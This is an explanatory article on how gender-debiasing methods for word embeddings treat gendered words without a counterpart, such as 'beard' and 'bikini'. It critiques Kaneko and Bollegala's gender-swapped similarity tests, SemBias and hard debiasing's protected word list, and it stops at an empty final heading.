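# Evaluating debiased word representations on gendered words that have no counterpart, such as beard and bikini

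## Gendered words with and without a counterpart

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a language-processing program. A training algorithm computes the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, so gender stereotypes in the text end up in the vectors. Debiasing methods try to remove these stereotypes by changing either the vectors or the text. A good method should stop "nurse" from being closer to female words than to male ones, but it should leave "beard" near male words, because the link between beards and men is largely factual and a program may need it.

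Researchers can check whether debiasing has removed gender from words that should be neutral far more easily than whether it has preserved gender in words that should keep it. "Nurse" should be as close to "he" as to "she". For "mother", researchers can check that it differs from "father" in the way "she" differs from "he". "Beard" has no such counterpart and should not be equally close to "he" and "she", so word pairs can't be used to determine how male it should be.

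### From word vectors to a gender direction

The standard account of gender in embeddings comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They worked mainly with an embedding trained on Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each word. One can picture each word as an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

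$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows.

Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", which suggests that one direction in the space represents gender. A single pair gives a noisy estimate of this direction, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and extracted the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. This gender direction is written $g$ and scaled to length 1.

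The simplest way to debias a word is to remove whatever part of its vector lies along $g$:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

This operation is a projection, illustrated here with a toy two-dimensional embedding. The first coordinate represents gender, with male positive, and the second runs from grooming (negative) to medicine (positive). "He" is at (1, 0) and "she" is at (−1, 0), so $g$ = (1, 0).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Vector after projection | Cosine with either, after |
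|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.6 | (0, 0.8) | 0 |
| beard | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.6 | (0, −0.8) | 0 |

For "nurse", $w \cdot g$ is −0.6, so the formula adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and brings it to zero. For "beard" it subtracts 0.6, with the same result. Both words keep their second coordinate, so a program can still tell medicine from grooming. Neither has any gender left. (In a real embedding "he" and "she" have a lot in common, so the two cosines would come out about equal instead of zero.)

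The formula has no term for why a word leans one way, and in real embeddings a word's position along $g$ doesn't show the reason either. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition and for others that are gendered by stereotype. They then guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he", and were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The she–he contrast therefore captures both kinds of association almost equally well, and a method that erases one along that line also erases the other.

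Projection also removes less gender information than it seems to. According to *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), stereotyped words such as "receptionist" and "hairdresser" still group together after the gender direction is removed, because they remain similar to one another. The same may hold for "beard", whose vector could still carry male associations even if its component along $g$ is zero.

The obvious fix is to exempt some words from the projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues do in their "hard debiasing" method. The result then depends on which words are exempt.

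### Sorting the words

For this purpose English words fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What debiasing should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paired gendered words | mother and father, king and queen | keep the gender |
| Unpaired gendered words | beard, bikini, uterus | keep the gender, in the view of most researchers who discuss them |
| Stereotyped words | nurse, programmer | remove the gender |
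| Neutral words | table, keyboard | leave neutral |

Gendered words without a counterpart have received little separate attention. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "beard" and "uterus" in passing as arguably gender-specific words without a pair. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) uses "beard" and "bikini" as examples of words whose gender associations are worth keeping.

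"No pair" can mean two things. A word may lack an opposite-gender word, or it may lack a gender-neutral one. "Mother" has both: "father" on the other side and "parent" in the middle. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, compiled a list of such triplets, with 53 masculine words, 53 feminine words and only 28 neutral ones. "Emperor" and "empress" share "ruler" there, while the neutral slot for "king" and "queen" is empty. (English does have "monarch", so some of these gaps belong to the list and not to the language.)

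"Beard" has neither an opposite-gender counterpart nor a gender-neutral one. "Facial hair" is not a neutral counterpart because it also includes moustaches and stubble, so it differs from "beard" in more than gender. "Swimwear" is not a neutral counterpart to "bikini" for the same reason. "Parent", by contrast, differs from "mother" and "father" only in leaving gender unspecified.

Whether a gendered word has a counterpart matters because researchers edit text in two ways. Some replace a gendered word with its opposite, such as "mother" with "father", which only works if the word has one. Others use neutral words. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), for example, replaced "sister" with "sibling" to hide gender from readers. "King" and "queen" can be swapped for each other even where a list has no neutral word for them, but neither method changes "beard".

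Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a procedure that searches an embedding for pairs of words related as "she" is to "he", and had ten crowd workers judge each pair. All ten accepted sister–brother as a sensible analogy, and none called it a stereotype. The procedure has to return something even when a word has no counterpart, and it then returns a stereotyped association. For "mustache" it returned "ponytail", which two workers accepted as an analogy and four called a stereotype.

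### Lexical gender, social gender and the beard

"Mother" is gendered by definition, since it means a female parent. "Beard" and "bikini" refer to hair and a garment. "Beard" is associated with men because of biology and "bikini" with women because of dress customs, though both associations have exceptions.

Linguists' distinction between lexical and social gender helps here, up to a point. Lexical gender is a property of the word itself. In Cao and Daumé's example, "Every son loves his parents", the pronoun is "his" because maleness is part of the meaning of "son", even though the sentence refers to no particular son. Social gender consists of the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. Many listeners who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will assume the cousin is a woman, although neither noun has lexical gender. Hellinger and Bußmann's *Gender across languages* also treats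 the two as separate categories.

"Beard" fails the pronoun test for lexical gender, since the pronoun for a beard is "it". It behaves more like "librarian". Most listeners will infer from "My cousin has a beard" that the cousin is a man. But this inference is much safer than inferring a librarian's gender, and it rests mainly on who grows facial hair and less on expectations about roles, so calling it a stereotype seems wrong. "Bikini" is closer to social gender, which Cao and Daumé say includes dress.

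Researchers disagree about how to treat words such as "beard" and "bikini". Bolukbasi and colleagues keep "beard" on their list of gender-specific words, although they note that bearded women exist. They treat clothing words as neutral, reasoning that people of every gender wear any given type of clothing, and "bikini" is not on the list. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, protect both words because gender is closely tied to their meaning.

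Bartl and Leavy, by contrast, do not consider "bikini" a gendered word. Their program looks a noun up in three dictionaries and counts words such as "woman" and "man" in the definitions. It labelled "bikini", "soprano" and "menopause" as gendered, and they treat all three labels as errors. For "menopause", their reason is that some people who go through it do not identify as female, an argument that could extend to "beard". Kumar and colleagues also look for "man" or "woman" in dictionary definitions, but they treat a match as the reason to protect the word.

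I would be a mistake to settle this by appeal to what ordinary readers think, though their opinion is clear enough.

De Deyne, Warner and Perfors (2023) point out in *Common words, uncommon meanings* that few English words are gender-specific in the way "brother" and "sister" are, yet raters place "bra" on the feminine side and "beard" on the masculine side. Those ratings come from *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), for which about 33 people from the University of Glasgow community rated each of 5,553 English words on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected similar ratings for 24,037 Dutch words and predicted them accurately from data on which words people associate with each other.

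Such ratings show whether a word has a gender association and how strong it is, but not whether debiasing should preserve it. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters found "frog" and "cigar" male and "duck" and "heaven" female. Because raters assign gender to words like these, their ratings cannot be used to separate fact from stereotype.

### What counts as a good representation

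Debiasing can also damage a vector in ways that have nothing to do with gender, so researchers check the quality of an embedding before and after. They use three main kinds of check:

- agreement with people's ratings of how similar two words are
- the share of analogy puzzles solved, such as "man is to king as woman is to what?"
- performance in a later task, for example working out which person a pronoun refers to

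The usual score for the first check is Spearman's rank correlation. The tester ranks the word pairs by human rating, ranks them again by cosine, and compares the two orders. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of word pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

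Suppose people rank four pairs, from most to least similar, as mother–father, beard–man, nurse–hospital and beard–keyboard. If the cosines give the same order, $\rho$ is 1. Suppose a debiasing method then lowers the cosine of beard–man enough that nurse–hospital moves into second place. Two pairs have shifted by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ falls to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If beard–man had lost similarity but stayed in second place, $\rho$ would still be 1.

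Real tests have many more pairs. With 353 pairs, the size of one popular test, the same swap would lower a perfect score by less than one part in a million. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that hard debiasing moved their score on one set of similarity ratings from 54.5 to 54.1 and left their analogy score at 57.0. These results are decent evidence that debiasing preserved the embedding's overall quality, but almost no evidence about any single word. Analogy puzzles have a further limit, because nobody can write the fourth term of "man is to beard as woman is to what?"

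### Fixed embeddings and contextual models

Everything so far concerns fixed embeddings, in which a word has one vector wherever it occurs. Bartl and Leavy give the example of "colt", which can mean a young male horse or a brand of pistol, but has the same vector for both in a fixed embedding. A contextual language model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the words around it, and turns the result into probabilities for a missing or following word. Testers can therefore compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" in a given sentence instead of using cosines. This helps with unpaired words, because a tester can write a sentence about a person with a beard without needing a female version of "beard".

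However, these models have a problem similar to the one with projection. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compares prompts that test factual gender, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of the noun, with prompts that test stereotypical gender, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from a stereotype. When Veloso and Schütze switched off the individual units that contributed most to the stereotyped answers in the language models Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, the models also became sharply worse at the factual ones.

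## Word-similarity tests balanced by swapping gender

In 2019, Kaneko and Bollegala built a debiasing method for fixed embeddings that aimed to remove stereotyped gender while keeping factual gender. This goal is older than the language models that Veloso and Schütze tested. Kaneko and Bollegala wanted to keep the gender associations of "beard" and "bikini" because applications such as recommendation systems could use them.

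They thought the standard word-similarity tests favoured stereotyped embeddings, so they also added gender-swapped copies of some word pairs. This works well for words like "mother", but for "beard" it can give the higher score to an embedding that has lost the association they wanted to keep.

### How the method works

Kaneko and Bollegala start from finished embeddings and don't need the text they were trained on. Their main embedding comes from GloVe, an algorithm that computes word vectors from how often words occur near each other. They ran it on English Wikipedia and got vectors of 300 numbers for 322,636 words. They then put a small share of these words on four lists.

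| List | Words | Where the words come from | What the method should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 223 | an earlier debiasing project | keep the femininity |
| Masculine | 223 | the same project | keep the masculinity |
| Neutral | 1,031 | the 3,000 most frequent English words, filtered by two annotators | keep them neutral |
| Stereotyped | 166 | professions compiled by Bolukbasi and colleagues | remove the gender |

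In the earlier project, *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe that confines gender information to certain coordinates of each vector.

An autoencoder then rewrites the vectors. It consists of two small neural networks. The encoder $E$ turns a word's vector $w$ into a new one, which will be the debiased vector, and the decoder $D$ tries to recover the original from it. Training adjusts the networks to make a total loss as small as possible, and this loss has four parts. The reconstruction loss measures how far the decoder's output is from the original vector:

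$$L_r = \sum_{w} \|D(E(w)) - w\|^2$$

If it is small, the new vectors have kept most of the information in the old ones.

The feminine loss needs another small network, $C_f$, which takes the new vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how feminine the word is. With $V_f$ for the feminine list,

$$L_f = \sum_{w \in V_f} \big(C_f(E(w)) - 1\big)^2 + \sum_{w \notin V_f} C_f(E(w))^2$$

Suppose $C_f$ outputs 0.8 for "mother" and 0.3 for "nurse". The target for "mother" is 1, so the error of 0.2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss. The target for "nurse" is 0, so the error of 0.3 adds 0.3² = 0.09. The masculine loss $L_m$ works the same way, with its own network and the masculine list.

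The last part deals with the gender direction. Kaneko and Bollegala take a set $\Omega$ of paired words, subtract the new vector of the feminine word from that of the masculine word in each pair, and average the differences. They then penalise any neutral or stereotyped word (the lists $V_n$ and $V_s$) that has a component along the result:

$$v_g = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(f,\,m)\,\in\,\Omega}\big(E(m) - E(f)\big), \qquad L_g = \sum_{w \,\in\, V_n \cup V_s}\big(v_g \cdot E(w)\big)^2$$

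The new vectors change as training goes on, so they recompute $v_g$ after every pass through the data. The total loss is a weighted sum of the four parts. Reconstruction has a weight of 1.0 and each of the three gender terms a weight of 0.0001:

$$L = L_r + 0.0001\,(L_f + L_m + L_g)$$

They chose these weights using 80 words, 20 from each list. The four losses are on different scales, so gender didn't necessarily have a ten-thousandth of the influence. But when they raised the gender weights, the reconstructions got worse, and they concluded that accurate reconstruction is an important requirement in debiasing.

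The decoder has to recover the original vectors of stereotyped words too, including the femininity of "nurse", which is in tension with removing the stereotype. Either the new vector still holds that information somewhere off the gender direction, or the decoder has learned to infer it from the rest of the word's meaning. In the first case, the method leaves the kind of residue that *Lipstick on a Pig* found after projection.

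For unpaired gendered words, the design has an advantage over projection because only the gender direction needs pairs. The masculine loss needs only a list of masculine words, and Kaneko and Bollegala note that the two gendered lists don't have to correspond word for word, so "beard" can go on the masculine list without a feminine counterpart.

### Whether "beard" and "bikini" are on the lists

The four lists hold 1,643 words, about half a percent of the vocabulary. The encoder also changes the representations of all the other words, but none of the loss's gender terms apply to them directly. So it matters whether the two examples from the introduction are on the lists.

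"Beard" is very probably in Zhao and colleagues' lists of gendered words. The word list in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) combines their masculine and feminine files with some extra gendered words, and "beards" is among the fifty entries printed there. In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues took their lists from one used in a 2021 paper by Kaneko and Bollegala. Their masculine list includes "beard", but their feminine list doesn't include "bikini". This is only weak evidence that "bikini" was missing from the source list, because they kept only words that their language models process as a single unit.

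A dataset that accompanies *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on "bikini". It includes a list of 222 gendered pairs, which very likely goes back to the same source as the combined list, since both contain such rare entries as "andrology" and "sororal". The list does not include "bikini", but it pairs "beard" with "toque", a kind of hat, as its feminine counterpart, and "beards" with "toques".

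Dinan and colleagues' documentation describes the list as common nouns with a masculine and a feminine variant, but "toque" doesn't fit that description. In their paper, they complain that existing English lists contain only explicitly binary words such as "sister" and "brother". The entry for "beard" shows what can go wrong when a list of such pairs includes another kind of word. A list in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) has many of the same pairs, including "ballet dancer" and "ballerina", but covers only words for people, which excludes both "toque" and "beard".

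The method probably protects "beard" directly, but whether it protects "bikini" depends on how the encoder generalises from other words. Kaneko and Bollegala also reuse the words from their pairs in the two gendered lists. If beard–toque was one of those pairs, the difference between facial hair and a hat makes up a small part of their gender direction.

### Why they changed the similarity tests

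The people who rated the word pairs in similarity tests had their own stereotypes. In MEN, a test with 3,000 word pairs, raters judged "sexy" more similar to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". Several tests pair "soldier" with masculine words, with high ratings, and none pairs it with a feminine word. As Kaneko and Bollegala point out, a biased embedding can therefore score well. Successfully debiasing an embedding might even lower its score.

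Their remedy was to balance the tests. Wherever a pair contains a word with an opposite-gender counterpart, they add a copy with the counterpart in its place and give it the same rating. (baby, mother) yields (baby, father), and whatever number raters gave the first pair now also belongs to the second. They collected no new ratings. They did this for six tests:

| Test | Pairs before | Pairs after | Added |
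|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 (WS) | 353 | 366 | 13 |
| Rubenstein–Goodenough (RG) | 65 | 77 | 12 |
| MTurk | 771 | 784 | 13 |
| Rare Words (RW) | 2,034 | 2,042 | 8 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 3,122 | 122 |
| SimLex | 999 | 1,043 | 44 |
| Total | 7,222 | 7,434 | 212 |

The 212 new pairs increase the total by about 3%. The share varies a lot, from 0.4% in RW to 18% in RG.

Copying a rating assumes that two pairs should be equally similar, regardless of how people would rate them. That is the purpose of copying for "soldier", but "sexy" is messier because MEN already has ratings for it with both male and female words. Copying the high rating for (sexy, girl) would make "sexy" and "boy" very similar, and copying the lower rating for (sexy, man) would make "sexy" and "woman" less similar. The balanced test would then be symmetrical between the genders, but it would imply some odd things about the meaning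 of "sexy".

### What the balanced tests showed

Kaneko and Bollegala compared seven embeddings. The three baselines are plain GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe. The other four come from running GloVe and GN-GloVe each through the autoencoder with the gender terms switched off (AE), to isolate the autoencoder's own effect, and through the full gender-preserving method (GP). The table gives the Spearman correlations on the balanced tests, multiplied by 100.

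| Embedding | WS | RG | MTurk | RW | MEN | SimLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 62.9 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 37.5 | 72.6 | 35.9 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 63.1 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 37.4 | 72.5 | 36.1 |
| GN-GloVe | 63.7 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 40.1 | 74.5 | 38.1 |
| AE (GloVe) | 62.6 | **76.8** | 64.1 | 35.8 | 71.5 | 35.9 |
| AE (GN-GloVe) | 62.6 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 38.9 | 73.4 | 37.7 |
| GP (GloVe) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 35.0 |
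| GP (GN-GloVe) | **64.3** | 72.2 | **67.4** | **43.3** | **75.5** | **39.5** |

They write that the two GP embeddings perform best on the balanced versions of all six tests. Their own table contradicts this. GP (GN-GloVe) leads on five tests and comes last on RG, where the best score belongs to the autoencoder without any debiasing. GP (GloVe) doesn't lead anywhere. It ties with plain GloVe on RG and has the lowest score of all seven embeddings on the other five tests. (RG has only 77 pairs, so its order is the least reliable.)

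Their more modest claim, that GP (GloVe) is comparable to GloVe, is fair if a loss of up to 2.7 points counts as comparable. The method raises GN-GloVe's scores on five tests but lowers GloVe's on the same five. The reason is unclear, and they don't explain it.

The table shows little sign that balancing had the intended effect. If the original tests favoured stereotyped embeddings, a debiased embedding should catch up with GloVe once the swapped pairs are added. But GP (GloVe) is 1.9 points behind GloVe on both the original and the balanced WS test, and 2.2 points behind on both versions of MEN, which received more than half of the new pairs. The gap changes by no more than 0.2 points on any of the six tests. Hard-debiased GloVe moves just as little relative to GloVe.

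The stereotyped pairs may have had little influence on the original scores, or 3% more pairs may be too few to offset them. Either way, the balanced scores are mostly the same as the original ones. They support the conclusion that the method did limited damage to the embedding in general, which the original tests had already supported.

### Three pairs and what swapping does to them

What balancing means for unpaired words depends on the pair in which they occur.

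Swapping gender in the pair (baby, mother) gives (baby, father), a sensible addition to the test because fathers have babies too. An embedding in which "baby" is much closer to "mother" than to "father" has probably picked up a stereotype about who looks after babies, and the new pair lowers that embedding's score.

Swapping gender adds no new pair for (beard, moustache), because neither word has a counterpart. The original pair stays in the test, but it can't show whether "beard" has kept its gender. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, "beard" is at (0.6, −0.8). If "moustache" is at the same point, their cosine is 1. Projection removes the masculine component from both words, moving them to (0, −0.8), but their cosine is still 1, so the embedding can still get full marks.

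Swapping gender causes a problem for the pair (beard, man). "Man" has a counterpart but "beard" does not, so the rule produces (beard, woman) and gives it the same rating as (beard, man). If raters found beards and men closely related, the balanced test treats beards and women as equally closely related. An embedding that has kept the difference gets one of the two pairs wrong, while an embedding that has erased it can get both right. The same problem occurs with (bikini, woman), which produces (bikini, man).

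The rule works for (nurse, woman), because a test of debiasing should include a copy of that pair with "man" and the same rating. But the rule doesn't distinguish "nurse" from "beard", so the test has the same defect as projection, the debiasing method.

Kaneko and Bollegala give only one example of an added pair, (baby, father). It is not clear from the paper how many of the 212 pairs, if any, resemble (beard, woman). The objection is therefore to the rule, which may or may not have affected the published scores.

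The paper doesn't name the list used for swapping words. If the list included the 222 pairs, "beard" would have a counterpart, and (beard, moustache) could produce (toque, moustache), giving a hat and facial hair a high similarity rating.

### A worked example

A small invented test shows how large the effect can be. Embedding K keeps the gender of "beard", while embedding F removes it, so that "beard" is about as close to "woman" as to "man". The two embeddings give identical cosines on the original four pairs. Balancing then adds the pairs in the last two rows.

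| Pair | Human rating | Cosine in K | Cosine in F | Human rank | Rank in K | Rank in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beard–man | 9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| cup–mug | 8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| baby–mother | 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| car–tree | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| beard–woman (added) | 9 (copied) | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| baby–father (added) | 7 (copied) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

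Both embeddings rank the pairs in the first four rows in the same order as the raters, so both score 1.0 on the original test.

With six pairs there are ties, because every copied rating equals the one it came from. Tied pairs share the average of their ranks, which is why beard–man and beard–woman both have a human rank of 1.5. The short formula for $\rho$ no longer holds exactly. The general version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. With $r_i$ for the human ranks, $s_i$ for the embedding's ranks and 3.5 as the average rank of six pairs, it is

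$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - 3.5)(s_i - 3.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - 3.5)^2 \;\sum_i (s_i - 3.5)^2}}$$

The two sums under the root are 16.5 and 17.5 for both embeddings, and the square root of their product is about 16.99. The numerator is 9 for K and 16.5 for F, so K scores 9/16.99 ≈ 0.53 and F scores 16.5/16.99 ≈ 0.97. F's score is the highest possible here for an embedding without ties of its own.

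The two embeddings tied before balancing, but the one with no gender component in "beard" now scores clearly higher. Nearly all of K's loss comes from beard–woman, which is near the top of the test's ranking but fifth in K's. Baby–father lowers neither embedding's score, and if it were the only pair added, both would score 0.97.

The copied rating causes the problem, and the new pair would be useful without it. Suppose people rate beard–woman themselves and give it a 3. K, the embedding that kept the association, then ranks the six pairs in the same order as they do, apart from one tie. It now scores higher than F, with 0.99 against F's reduced score of 0.64.

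In a real test, a single pair affects the score much less. If an embedding otherwise agrees perfectly with the raters, moving one pair from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers $\rho$ by $6/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The drop is 0.077 for the balanced RG test and 0.002 for MEN, or 7.7 and 0.2 points on the scale of the results table. GP (GN-GloVe) and GN-GloVe differ by 1.5 points on RG, so one bad pair could produce that gap. They differ by one point on MEN, where it would take several bad pairs to produce the gap. A large test is less affected by a few wrong pairs of this kind for the same reason that it is insensitive to any single word.

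### Why not ask people again?

Kaneko and Bollegala write that, ideally, people would rate the balanced tests afresh, but that this would be costly and inconsistent with the original ratings. They therefore use the copied ratings as a proxy.

The point about inconsistency matters more than the one about cost, since rating 212 pairs is a small job, though rating all 7,434 is a large one. A rank correlation compares every pair with every other pair, so if new raters were slightly more generous than the original raters, all the new pairs would move up the ranking together, and an embedding would gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to gender. Researchers could have the new raters also rate some of the old pairs and use those ratings to adjust the scale, but that would be a study of its own, and the paper was about a debiasing method.

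Copying ratings also has an advantage that they don't mention. New raters might well judge (soldier, woman) less similar than (soldier, man), which would restore the stereotype that balancing was meant to remove. A copied rating is therefore better for "soldier", although a new one is better for "beard". Choosing between them requires deciding which associations are stereotypes, and researchers disagree about "bikini" in particular.

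It would take less work to leave such cases out, swapping (baby, mother) but making no copy of any pair that contains a word like "beard". In the worked example, K and F would then tie again. Keeping the association would no longer lower K's score, but it wouldn't raise it either. This option also requires a list of unpaired gendered words.

### SemBias, a test made of pairs

Similarity tests were there to measure general quality. To measure gender itself, Kaneko and Bollegala used SemBias, a test that Zhao and colleagues had created for GN-GloVe. Each item consists of four word pairs:

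- a definitional pair, such as waiter–waitress
- a stereotyped pair, such as doctor–nurse
- two pairs of related words with no gender difference, such as dog–cat and cup–lid

For each pair $(a, b)$, the tester computes the cosine between $a - b$ and he − she, then selects the pair with the highest cosine. If the embedding is well debiased, this should nearly always be the definitional pair. Random guessing would select that pair 25% of the time. The test has 440 items, one for each combination of 22 definitional pairs and 20 stereotyped pairs.

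Two of the 22 definitional pairs were not used in training. The 40 items that contain them form a subset, which should show whether a method also works for gendered words it was not trained on. The table gives the percentage of items for which each embedding picked the definitional or the stereotyped pair. In the remaining items, it picked a pair with no gender difference.

| Embedding | Definitional, all 440 | Stereotyped, all 440 | Definitional, subset of 40 | Stereotyped, subset of 40 |
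|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1 | 9.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| AE (GloVe) | 82.7 | 8.2 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| AE (GN-GloVe) | 98.0 | 1.6 | 77.5 | 17.5 |
| GP (GloVe) | 84.3 | 8.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| GP (GN-GloVe) | 98.4 | 1.1 | 82.5 | 12.5 |

GP (GN-GloVe) has the best figures in all four columns and is significantly better than GloVe and hard-debiased GloVe on both sets of items. However, much of the improvement does not come from the gender terms. GP (GloVe) picks the definitional pair in 371 items and plain GloVe in 353, but the autoencoder without gender terms already gains 11 of those 18 items. Each item in the subset is worth 2.5 points, so the full method is only one item ahead of the plain autoencoder there when both start from GloVe, and two items ahead when both start from GN-GloVe.

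The subset's 40 items also provide less evidence than 40 independent items would, because they all reuse the same two definitional pairs. If an embedding represents one of these pairs badly, up to 20 items go wrong together. Kaneko and Bollegala's confidence intervals assume independent items, so they are probably too narrow.

Hard debiasing does better than GloVe on the full test but falls to 25% on the subset, the level of random guessing. A plausible explanation is that it did not classify the words in the two unseen pairs as gendered, and so removed their component along the gender direction as it does for neutral words. If neither $a$ nor $b$ has a component along that direction, their difference has none either. Unpaired words that are missing from a list of protected words would lose their gender component in the same way.

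SemBias can't directly test gendered words that have no counterpart, such as "beard". It measures the difference between two words, and that difference points along he − she only if the words differ in little besides gender, as "waiter" and "waitress" do. Any word paired with "beard" would differ from it in other ways too. The difference between "beard" and "toque" is mostly that between hair and a hat. Even "beard" and "bikini", a masculine word and a feminine one, would get a low cosine chiefly because one is facial hair and the other is swimwear. A low score on such a pair therefore wouldn't show whether "beard" had lost its masculinity.

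The analogy puzzles in the paper have the same limitation. Kaneko and Bollegala used three sets of them as another check on general quality and found no significant loss. On the largest set, with 19,556 questions, GP (GloVe) scored 69.9% and GloVe 70.3%. The gap was larger on a set of 7,999 grammatical questions, where GP (GloVe) scored 51.3% and GloVe 53.8%. The autoencoder alone accounts for about half of that gap.

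### The plot of gendered words

The paper's closest thing to a direct check is a plot of the cosine between he − she and each of a selection of gender-oriented, neutral and stereotyped words, with positive values for masculine words. Kaneko and Bollegala drew one panel each for GloVe, GN-GloVe, hard-debiased GloVe and GP (GloVe).

This measurement takes one word at a time, so "beard" needs no counterpart. One could compare the word's cosine before and after debiasing to see how much of its masculine association remains.

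In plain GloVe, gender-oriented and stereotyped words spread about equally far from zero, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with words from crowd workers. Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe shrink the values of stereotyped and neutral words to a similar extent. Hard debiasing also shifts gender-oriented words towards the masculine side, which is surprising because it is supposed to leave them unchanged. GP (GloVe) reduces the values of stereotyped words and keeps those of gender-oriented and neutral words close to their GloVe values. The method was designed to produce this pattern, which is better evidence that it preserves gender information than any of the similarity scores.

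The plot is still limited evidence. The paper describes the pattern in words and gives no averages, so a reader can't tell exactly what "almost" means. It also doesn't state whether the encoder was trained on the plotted words. If it was, the plot shows that the method can preserve the gender of words on its lists, which is much easier than preserving it for a word like "bikini". The plot also covers only one direction, so a gendered word may keep its cosine with that direction while its neighbours change.

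There is also no target value for words without a counterpart. Leaving gender-oriented words at their original GloVe positions is a good result only if those positions were right. We can check "mother" against "father", but "beard" has no such comparison. Its original cosine may reflect both the fact that men grow beards and other associations with bearded men in Wikipedia, and leaving it unchanged would preserve both.

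Kaneko and Bollegala confirm in a footnote that their two examples, "beard" and "bikini", have the expected associations in the original GloVe vectors. In the text of the paper, they report no cosine for either word after debiasing.

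## Protected word lists and the bias scores that depend on them

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, preserves a word's gender only if the word is on a list of gender-specific words. The list they printed includes "beard" but not "bikini". Scores for the remaining bias also depend on word lists. If a list of supposedly neutral words includes an unpaired gendered word, the score counts that word's gender as bias.

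### Building the list

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in their Google News embedding and kept the 26,377 that were short and entirely lower-case. From these they took every word whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, contains "female", "man", "sister" or a similar word. Some matches were wrong, such as "mating", whose definition mentions a male and a female. They checked the matches by hand, treated a word as neutral when in doubt, and ended up with a seed list of 218 gender-specific words.

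The full embedding has 3 million entries, too many to sort this way. They therefore trained a linear classifier, which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of vectors, to separate the 218 words from the rest of the 26,377. They then ran it on the remaining entries, which brought the list to 6,449 words. The classifier's accuracy was about 95% when gender-specific and neutral words counted equally, but its F-score, which penalises both missed words and false alarms, was only 0.63 out of 1. The list that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published with their code has only 1,441 words, and they don't explain the difference with the code.

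The classifier never ran on the 26,377 common words, so it couldn't add any that the researchers had left off the seed list. This matters for unpaired words because many of them are common.

| Word | On the seed list? | What happens to its component along the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| beard, beards | yes | stays |
| menopause, uterus, womb | yes | stays |
| ovarian cancer, prostate cancer | yes | stays |
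| mustache, breast | no | disappears |
| bra, breastfeeding | no | disappears |
| bikini | no | almost certainly disappears |

("Almost certainly" because "bikini" is common enough that it should be among the 26,377.)

The protected list includes "beard" but not "mustache". Either the dictionary definition of "mustache" doesn't mention men or the researchers removed the word by hand. Either way, the method treats two kinds of facial hair in opposite ways, and it's hard to think of an application where this would be useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of words is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

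Other researchers have nevertheless reused the list as it is or with small changes. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) prints a filtered version that still contains "menopause", "uterus" and "womb". WEFE, a software library for measuring bias in embeddings, has a function that downloads the 2016 word sets.

### Two fates for an unpaired word

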